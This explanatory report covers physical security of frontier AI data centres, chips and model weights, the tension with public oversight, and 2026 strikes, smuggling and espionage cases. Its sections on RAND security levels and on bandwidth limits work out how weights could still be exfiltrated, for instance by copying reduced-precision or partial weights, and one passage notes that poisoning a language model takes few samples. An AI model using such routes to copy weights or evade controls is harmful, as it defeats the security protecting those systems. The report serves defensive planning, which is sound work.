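# Physical security of frontier AI compute and public oversight of it

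## What is protected, against whom, and who asks to see inside

Frontier compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its physical security means keeping thieves, saboteurs and hostile governments away from the hardware and the models stored on it. Public oversight means finding out what operators are building, what it costs, how safe it is and who controls it. The two conflict because overseers need some knowledge of how a site works to judge it, and guards generally want few people to have that knowledge.

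In late November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI data centres, was tracking 99 of them, with capacity for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. With cooling and other overheads, the sites can draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of measurement. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

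### Chips, data centres and weights

Chips are valuable and small enough for a thief to carry. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a site at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networking. At that rate, Colossus 2 holds some $32 billion of hardware, or roughly $22,000 for each H100-equivalent. US export controls keep the best chips from some foreign buyers, giving smugglers another reason to want them. The think tank IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that an attacker could also tamper with hardware, cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed.

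Nobody can move a data centre or hide one this large. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the walls or onto the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Satellites can also photograph the backup generators and the substation that connects the site to the grid. After a report that Amazon was building in one Mississippi county, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and confirmed what they found by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment by multiplying the capacity of one unit by the number of units, then dividing by an allowance for heat from other sources. For a Google site in Nebraska, their estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. Permits are the other main source of information, since diesel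 generators pollute the air and operators normally need permission to run them. The method has gaps because some Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans and small sites attract little notice. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

Weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are files on machines that someone can reach, even though they seem the least physical of the three assets. Most of those machines are in data centres, but Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI from state attackers, said that some labs still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The research organisation RAND (2024), whose study of weight security supplies much of the field's vocabulary, put the size of a frontier model in the terabytes. That size helps the defender,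 because an engineer can memorise a clever algorithm, which may be only a few lines of code, but not terabytes of weights.

The AI company Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025. The limits make a large copy show up as unusual traffic, which security systems can block. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabits a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to get out. Limits on network traffic do not stop a person from leaving with the storage device. RAND sorted 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories, one of which is unauthorised physical access, including armed break-in and military takeover in the most extreme cases. It warned that spending on one category does not make up for gaps in another.

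A thief who gets the weights avoids most of the expense of building a model. RAND cited reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. The thief can also remove the safeguards the developer added.

### Theft, sabotage and seizure

Theft is taking chips, or copying weights or designs, without the owner's consent. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. An owner whose weights or designs are copied still has the originals and may never notice the theft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but some cases may have gone undetected or undisclosed.

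Sabotage is damaging or corrupting a facility, its supplies or a model so that it stops working or works wrongly. For example, drones hit Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Sabotage can also be much harder to notice. An attacker who corrupts training data might make a model only somewhat worse, and the developer could waste months before finding out why. Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes more attractive as rivals draw level, because a country that has caught up gains less from stealing a model and more from delaying its rival's next one.

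Seizure is taking control of chips, a data centre or a model by force, law or decree. If a host government sends soldiers to a foreign-owned data centre and orders the staff to keep it running, it gains the building, the chips and quite possibly the weights, all in working order. The owner's own government could take them by statute. RAND noted that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil, and IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting in the West to push many new sites abroad.

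Of the three, secrecy helps most against a thief planning to copy weights, who would benefit from knowing how the operator protects them. Someone who wants to bomb a building needs little more than its position, which a satellite image shows. A host state that approved the plans and supplies the electricity already knows most of what it would need to seize the site.

### RAND's five Security Levels

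RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. To make claims about protection comparable, it divided attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a Security Level (SL) to match each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Physical measures at the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Whatever an ordinary cloud provider has |
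| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Guards or locks at all times, regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | More guards, a record of all access, no personal devices near the weights |
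| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections, most communication disabled in hardware |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought companies would probably need national security agencies' help to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper rows of the table are therefore best read as an informed compromise.

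No public register records which security level each company has reached. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. That month Anthropic described its controls as aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which fits the guess. Both accounts are now a year and a half old.

The levels also rate only how well weights are protected from theft, mostly by a foreign state working by stealth. A data centre could meet SL5 and still be knocked offline by a drone strike. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft that treats physical security as the foundation for everything else, therefore sets different building requirements depending on whether the operator is worried about theft alone or also about sabotage.

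### Who asks, and what they need to know

Residents near a proposed site ask mainly about water and electricity, which were also the main community concerns in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about data centres. The study recommends that operators disclose water and electricity use together for each site, along with the cooling technology, because saving one can mean using more of the other. Evaporative cooling uses water to save electricity, while closed-loop and air cooling save water but may use more electricity. An operator that publishes only one figure can therefore look efficient by choosing a cooling method that uses more of the other resource.

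Local councils decide on zoning and permits, so they need information about a project before they vote. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a policy paper on Georgia, says that proposals often surface late in the permitting process. It proposes that every large data centre report its annual water use, peak and total power, generator running time and planned expansion. Councils can also halt new data centres, as the Champaign County board did in April 2026, when it imposed a year-long moratorium after residents objected to the projected demand for energy and water.

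*Beyond PUE* (2026), which describes the Champaign case, argues that the figures operators usually publish cover less than communities want to know. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy a whole facility uses divided by the energy its computers use. A huge site can have an excellent ratio and still overload a small town's grid. AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, but utilities have to plan for the hours when they draw all of it. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) makes the same case for water, and asks for audited figures on peak as well as annual use.

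A state utility commission needs to know what a site adds to the cost of the grid, so it can decide how much of that cost households should pay. A national AI regulator would be more interested in security and in the models themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, would require US companies to tell the government how they protect their weights, where their large data centres are, when they start a frontier training run, and what large computing jobs they run for foreign customers. Data-centre audits would also help show that no one had diverted chips in breach of export controls.

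Legislators need totals across many sites and a way to tell whether the laws and subsidies they voted for are working. Auditors need enough access to check an operator's figures against meters and records. *Beyond PUE* cites the limits of public records, encountered in its own research, as part of its case for third-party audits. Reporters need permits, contracts and people willing to talk, and others build on what they find. For example, the *New York Times* first alerted Epoch AI to the Amazon sites in Mississippi.

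Among the parties that ask to see inside AI data centres, foreign states are usually listed last but ask for the most access. If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves open whether inspectors would need to watch every data centre above 1,000 H100-equivalents or only those above 100,000. It suggests confining a model's weights to a few known places, under security strong enough that another party could verify it. Security and inspection would then partly reinforce each other. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise suggests that hardware built to keep weights from leaving could support verifiable promises about where and how a model runs.

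### Four kinds of facts

These requests cover very different information, which falls into four kinds:

- Location and resource use: where a site is, how much power and water it takes at the peak and over a year, how it cools its chips, and how far it will expand.
- Ownership and public money: who owns the land, building and chips, what tax relief the owner receives, and who pays for new power lines and water mains.
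- Security design: how guards, barriers, access rules and networks protect the chips and weights, and where they are weak.
- What the compute is used for: which company runs which models there, for which customers, and whether a frontier training run is under way.

Much of the first kind of information is already public, but water use remains an exception. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites US court filings in which operators and municipalities classed basic water data as trade secrets or confidential information. Ownership is often on record, but the owner may not be the user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user, and for many sites the rental arrangement is secret. Residents seldom need the security design, which is what an attacker would most want. RAND's measures for SL4 include treating details of the weight-security system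 as sensitive. One kind of information can still reveal another, since an analyst can estimate power from cooling equipment, and a rough number of chips from power.

It also matters who receives the information. Public disclosure reaches everyone, including attackers, and cannot be undone. The Georgia proposal in *The Infrastructure Equation* is an example, with an environmental and infrastructure report posted publicly. Disclosure to an overseer, meaning a regulator, auditor, legislature, court or inspectorate with a recognised claim to check the operator, reaches a limited number of people who may have to keep it confidential. The notices to government in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* are an example. A council that has signed a nondisclosure agreement can know things its voters do not. Sometimes operators tell neither the public nor an overseer. IAPS reports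 that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government.

### Four views on secrecy

Some people want to guard AI facilities like intelligence sites. They believe a capable rival state can exploit almost any detail, and they would share sensitive facts only with people who need them for their work. Supporters of a public right to know say that the people who provide a site's water, power and tax relief are entitled to the facts about that support, and that the operator should have to justify each exception. A third group would give the sensitive facts to vetted overseers and give the public a summary, a redacted text or a verdict. Advocates of inspection by rival states argue that governments will not trust one another's promises about AI until foreign inspectors can check the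 chips and weights, under limits that protect unrelated secrets.

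## Attacks, theft and smuggling so far

How much secrecy AI facilities need depends partly on which dangers are real. Air strikes are the best documented publicly, since a company can hardly hide them. There is least public information about espionage, which a victim may never notice.

### Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A drone also damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, without hitting it directly. Amazon confirmed the damage in both countries and attributed the Bahrain damage to a nearby strike, while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes it to debris from a downed drone. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage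 in some places.

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres designed so that if one zone fails, the others keep running. A second Bahrain zone went down in April, taking the whole region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes two updates that Amazon posted on 15 September. Amazon said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, where the damage had exceeded what its backup design could withstand. It also could not restore data held only in one of the three UAE zones, but was still working on the other two.

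Most customers restored backups or copied data they could still reach, then carried on in other regions. For them the outages were temporary, as Bloomberg Government had described them in April. Customers who kept everything in one of the lost zones could not recover this way.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. That explains why it chose Amazon, but is not evidence that these particular buildings were used for military work.

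About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre, but did not strike it. The UAE is reportedly reviewing the project, originally planned as a ten-square-mile campus, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The threats may have contributed to the review. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

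The Amazon sites were part of the company's general cloud business. Markovic and Haranas report the losses in some detail, but neither mentions AI training at the sites or the destruction of AI chips.

### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia has repeatedly struck Ukrainian telecommunications during its invasion. It stepped up its attacks on data centres from mid-September 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). The institute thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after battlefield setbacks.

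On 23 September drones damaged data centres in Kyiv, and about 100,000 households in and around the city had internet problems. Antoniuk (2026) gathered the providers' accounts in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*. Utels lost power at a data centre that held its core equipment, but reconnected most customers within about two hours. Pautina temporarily lost service on nearly half its network.

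Russia's purpose is in dispute. Its defence ministry said it had hit two named data centres that served Ukraine's military and intelligence agencies. Ukraine has not confirmed that Russia hit either one, and nobody has independently verified that they did military work. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the targets civilian infrastructure that people rely on for warnings of incoming missiles and drones.

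Days later, on 25 September, another strike damaged a data centre in a Kyiv office building, but its operator, Datagroup, kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day Russia hit a data centre run by another company, Cosmonova, and the resulting shutdown interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup site, and the company again served its customers from elsewhere.

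The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) lists ten targets in this campaign, mostly internet providers, web hosts and companies that carry television. It mentions no AI chips at any of them.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukraine hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, over four nights in October 2026. Kyiv called the attacks retaliation for Russia's strikes on similar targets. Benson (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Yandex had confirmed all three attacks. Two of the sites housed the company's three supercomputers.

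| Site | Night of the strike | Effect, according to Yandex | Supercomputers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | 7–8 October | Operations stopped completely | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Kaluga | 8–9 October | Part of the infrastructure out of action | None |
| Vladimir | 10–11 October | Whole site offline | Galushkin |

Ukraine then hit a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on 14 October, and four days later hit one that served the social network VKontakte. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) describes the Sberbank site as a data centre and AI hub. The Council on Foreign Relations says the site was still under construction, so it may have held few working chips.

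The facilities hit in October accounted for roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The damage disrupted banking, ride-hailing and online shopping, and arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions. By November Yandex and the other companies had restored most services, though the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex said it could not recover 2.84% of its cloud customers' data because the equipment had suffered critical damage and the affected customers had no backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

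The condition of the supercomputers is less certain. Four computing specialists interviewed by the outlet T-invariant were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) republished their reasoning. Yandex cools its servers with filtered outside air, so the fans could have drawn in smoke even if the flames never reached the machines. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board if enough of it settles there, and smoke can corrode the connectors. That summer Yandex had begun to introduce liquid cooling, which offers better protection in a fire, but the specialists doubted that it had converted every site.

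Yandex contradicted the specialists on 26 October, saying that all three machines were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer places, and that it would keep using them to train foundation language models, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The specialists were reasoning from the design of the buildings, and Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers. Even by the company's account, the machines were still offline more than two weeks after the first strike. Yandex had not commented on their condition before then, which shows how much outsiders depend on an operator's word about damage inside its buildings.

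The strikes on Sasovo and Vladimir are the clearest cases so far of military attacks on sites with AI chips. The supercomputers there run on Nvidia A100s, which Russia cannot easily replace because it has little access to advanced chips. They train language models, but not frontier ones. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. It cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

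### Why backups were not enough

Amazon and Yandex both had more than one site to fall back on, and both lost data when an attacker disabled several of them. Yandex had rehearsed for losing one of its six data centres, but not for losing three in four days. A drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data centre, so an attacker can hit several.

Ukraine has limited the harm from Russian strikes by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries. Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, so backups there are within range of the same drones as the primary servers.

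An AI company could protect its weights from bombing in the same way, by keeping copies in several countries. But each extra copy would give a thief another place to steal them from and make it harder to confine the weights to a few closely guarded sites. Copies also would not replace the chips, so a company that lost a large training site might still have its finished models but be unable to train the next one until it found more hardware.

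### Smuggled and stolen chips

Smugglers have mostly obtained AI chips by buying them and lying about where the chips were going. Alan Hao Hsu, who owned a company in Texas, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. That December, the US Justice Department announced that Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide that the buyers were in China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, while Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

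Other cases rest on allegations that were unproven when prosecutors announced them. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over a scheme run partly through a Florida company. It alleged that they sent 400 A100s to China, then tried to send 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. Investigators stopped the later shipments.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News (2026) reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing*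 (2026).

Thieves also steal hardware while it is being moved. In 2021 the manufacturer EVGA reported that thieves had stolen a shipment of its graphics cards from a truck in California. Those were gaming cards, so the case shows only that valuable chips are vulnerable to theft in transit.

Guards at data centres would not have stopped Hsu, who did not need to break into one. Checks on buyers and shipping papers are more useful against this kind of smuggling, as are audits that count the chips at their declared destination. These measures all require owners to tell an overseer more about where their chips are.

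### Stolen secrets and model weights

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer in Thiergart's example, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. While employed at Google, Ding copied documents about its chips and the systems that run them. The case shows that employees can take valuable designs out of a leading AI company, but the documents were not model weights.

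The best-known intrusion by an outsider is the 2023 breach of OpenAI, which the company did not report to the authorities. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in 2024, reporting that the intruder had read employees' discussions on an internal forum but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

The *International AI Safety Report* had no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. In September 2026, Shah and Feldman argued in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that foreign adversaries want model weights and could get at them through shared data centres, but they cited no confirmed theft.

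It is hard to judge how much this silence means, because victims may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. But the theft of a frontier model could be difficult to hide for long if a rival released the model or sold access to it. A government that used stolen weights only for its own intelligence work would be much harder to catch.

### Sharing a building with a rival

Shah and Feldman's argument concerns colocation, in which several companies rent racks of servers in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. By their figures, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity. An American AI company could be renting space inches from a Chinese company subject to Beijing's intelligence laws without either knowing, because landlords rarely tell one tenant about another.

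A shared building makes spying easier because many people have a legitimate reason to be there. Short-term contractors often do routine maintenance and replace servers. A tenant or technician with regular access could hide a listening device near another company's machines, or swap an ordinary component for one altered to send information elsewhere. Door cards, cameras and access logs are a weak defence against someone who is allowed in. Flaws in shared software or in the building's management systems can also let one tenant see into another's systems or disrupt them.

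The landlord typically looks after the building while the tenants protect their own data. A former White House cyber official told Bloomberg Government that sharing complicates the relationship when something goes wrong.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who train AI models on their servers. A separate rule, issued in January 2025, restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to use servers that held no other company's data. Shah and Feldman consider both efforts effectively dead. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved a plan to restrict sales of Chinese equipment to US data centres.

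The risk is plausible, but probably smaller for the largest training sites, where one company often occupies a whole building or campus. It may be greater where companies run finished models for customers abroad, since they take whatever space they can find in crowded markets such as Singapore and Kuala Lumpur. The weights are just as valuable there as at the training site. An AI company can reduce the risk by finding out who its neighbours are before it signs a lease, but landlords' secrecy about their tenants makes this harder.

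### Covert sabotage

There are few public examples of covert sabotage, and the closest recent case was at a satellite ground station, not a data centre. On the night of 23 September 2026, a fire damaged a switchboard and a generator at a station in Poland that connects Starlink satellites to the internet. The country's digital affairs minister said there were signs of arson, according to Antoniuk. Investigators had not established who was responsible or whether Russia was involved.

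In the United States, Bloomberg Government reported shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data centre, but no physical attack on a data centre itself. A security consultant it quoted warned that owners overlook supporting equipment, such as cooling and fire suppression, which an attacker could use to shut the servers down. The federal cybersecurity agency had wanted to study how a data-centre failure might spread to other sectors, such as health care, but a partial government shutdown halted that work.

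Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories have modelled how two rival countries might weaken each other's AI capabilities. According to Help Net Security, the methods in the model range from physical strikes to cyber operations and economic pressure. The researchers did not model tampering with the AI chip supply or corrupting training data, which they left for later work. Earlier research found that the number of corrupted samples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so this kind of sabotage would take few resources. The model does not yet include numerical simulation, and the researchers call its forecasts notional. It describes possible sabotage and is not evidence of how often sabotage has been attempted.

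War damage and chip smuggling are proven dangers, while fears about theft of frontier model weights and covert sabotage rest mostly on expert judgement. Governments and companies may know of cases they have not disclosed.

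## The case for guarding AI facilities like intelligence sites

People who want AI facilities guarded like intelligence sites are not reassured by the lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also reports that most skilled state intruders stay hidden for years. If so, a company that waits for proof of theft will act too late, since nobody can take back a copied file.

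### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI systems to do the work of AI researchers within a few years, and thought the country that got there first might gain a decisive military advantage. The essays describe security at the leading labs as little better than an ordinary start-up's. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect research ideas as well as model weights, because a rival with the right algorithms and enough chips could train a comparable model itself. He thought this would require isolated data centres with the physical security of a military base, secure rooms for researchers and strict vetting, and that companies could not manage it without the government.

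RAND's 2024 study is more cautious. It describes what it would take to reach each Security Level but leaves open which models need which level. Its main support for the strict view is its finding that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice cannot protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded that all the new US AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that *TIME* saw a redacted version of the report, while the full version, according to Gladstone, had circulated inside the White House. Readers outside government therefore could not check some of the evidence.

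In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, argued that companies will spend too little on security because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a break-in. For example, if a foreign state hid a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits would be unaffected. A company that spent heavily on security would also fall behind competitors that did not.

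The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the argument into plans companies can build from. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre providers. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

Much of the published case comes from a small group of people, some of whom sell security services, so these documents are less independent of one another than they look. Nevo is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, which argues for government help with security. Dan Lahav, another author of RAND's study, co-founded Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations, and people from Irregular also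 contributed to the Task Force's draft standard. These ties don't show that the documents are wrong about the threat, and RAND also interviewed government and industry experts.

### What the SL5 draft would require

The Task Force published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, because companies cannot add these quickly once they need them.

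The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion, and help from a state's existing spy networks and infrastructure. That budget is about 3% of the value of the hardware in Colossus 2, so a state might well consider it worth spending. The main user the Task Force has in mind is a lab close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could cut the model off from the outside world.

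Work on protected models takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can extend to several sites over encrypted lines. Traffic on each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose it. The Task Force is unsure whether even this would keep a capable state out of a long-distance line.

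Inside the air-gapped network, the weights stay in smaller isolated zones called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so researchers cannot try new code on the spot. Elsewhere on the network, they can run experiments that do not need direct access to the weights. The AI chips have to keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, so that someone who controls the surrounding computer cannot read it. Chips on sale do not fully meet this requirement, and their makers' security plans leave out physical attacks.

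Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Anything too large for the connection has to travel under guard on an encrypted storage device. This could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training.

The draft's rules for rooms borrow from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which sets the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind them. Phones, cameras, microphones and wireless equipment stay outside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

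Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with the work they do. A skilled spy can sometimes recover information from either. The draft therefore calls for shielded rooms, filtered power supplies and shielded cabinets for the machines that process protected models. The cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide range of frequencies. The Task Force is still asking whether a weaker specification would be enough.

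At least two staff with the highest clearance must be present in these rooms at all times, and everyone else, including equipment vendors and staff one level down, needs a constant escort. Two people must also approve any sensitive operation on the weights, so that a bribed or blackmailed employee cannot act alone.

**Staff vetting.** Every job falls into one of five levels, depending on how much access it gives to protected models and critical equipment. All staff fill in a background questionnaire modelled on the one for US government clearances. The company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their references. From the middle level up, staff have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at higher levels must also give notice of travel, and those at the top level face restrictions after they leave the company. The company repeats the screening every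 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

To protect its supply chain, the company keeps a list of its suppliers, checks parts for tampering and counterfeits, and tests a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. It also holds data from outside in a separate area until the data has passed screening. The Task Force concedes that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has corrupted.

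An air-gapped facility still needs the supply-chain checks. RAND cites reports that Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in through hacked suppliers. It also lists breaches at several US intelligence agencies, so even the sites the draft takes as its model can be breached.

### The arithmetic of a bandwidth limit

The protection a bandwidth limit gives is unusually easy to calculate. One terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, copying them takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, even if the thief has the whole connection and nobody notices. The time doubles if the model is twice as large or the connection is half as fast.

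But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with only four bits kept for each weight. If the original has 16, the time falls from 93 days to 23. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. That would cut the time further, to about six days. RAND advises companies to assume that the effective size of a model is no more than a tenth of its file size, which gives about nine days in this example.

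RAND suggests a much tighter limit for SL4, under which the data leaving the protected system in a year might total no more than 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 13 kilobits per second, some 80 times slower than in the example. At that rate, copying all the weights would take 20 years, and copying a useful tenth of them would take two.

That speed would still allow roughly 260 words of plain English out every second, which is enough for a research team but not for a service with millions of customers. The SL5 draft gives no figure of its own, but it suggests saving bandwidth by sending out only results and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be very useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate use.

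The method relies on model weights being far larger than anything the company needs to send out. RAND warns that the method could stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. It also does not protect research ideas.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for a data centre that would meet SL5 but only run finished models (inference). The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connected partly by data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. For the most important components, the paper recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component does what its designers specified.

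In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. It now says that companies or governments could build one of these sites today with proven technology. Such a site is easier to protect than a whole lab because its software is fixed, few connections lead out and few people need to enter. Training requires frequent code changes and constant traffic between large numbers of chips, so the design leaves open whether a frontier training site could meet the same standard.

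RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that their restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. It proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the sites are still only planned. Nevo had suggested a similar order in 2025, with small inference sites first and full-scale SL5 data centres later.

### What the companies say they have reached

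Anthropic's statements in 2026 mostly describe its plans and its recommendations for others. In February it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models improve. The old version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not implement the required protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new version drops this commitment and makes SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it acted alone it might fall behind less careful companies, which would be bad for safety. The revision did not weaken any protections already in place.

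Those protections are well short of SL5. The 2026 policy requires protection against insiders as well as the non-state attackers Anthropic had in mind in 2025, a level of protection that roughly matches RAND's SL3. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it needs to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, listing security first.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the SL4 recommendation but finds it odd that Anthropic does not hold itself to it. Mowshowitz argues that if the industry needs SL4 to be safe, a company doing less is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic's reply about competition explains why it does less, but its models are still easier to steal than they would be under SL4.

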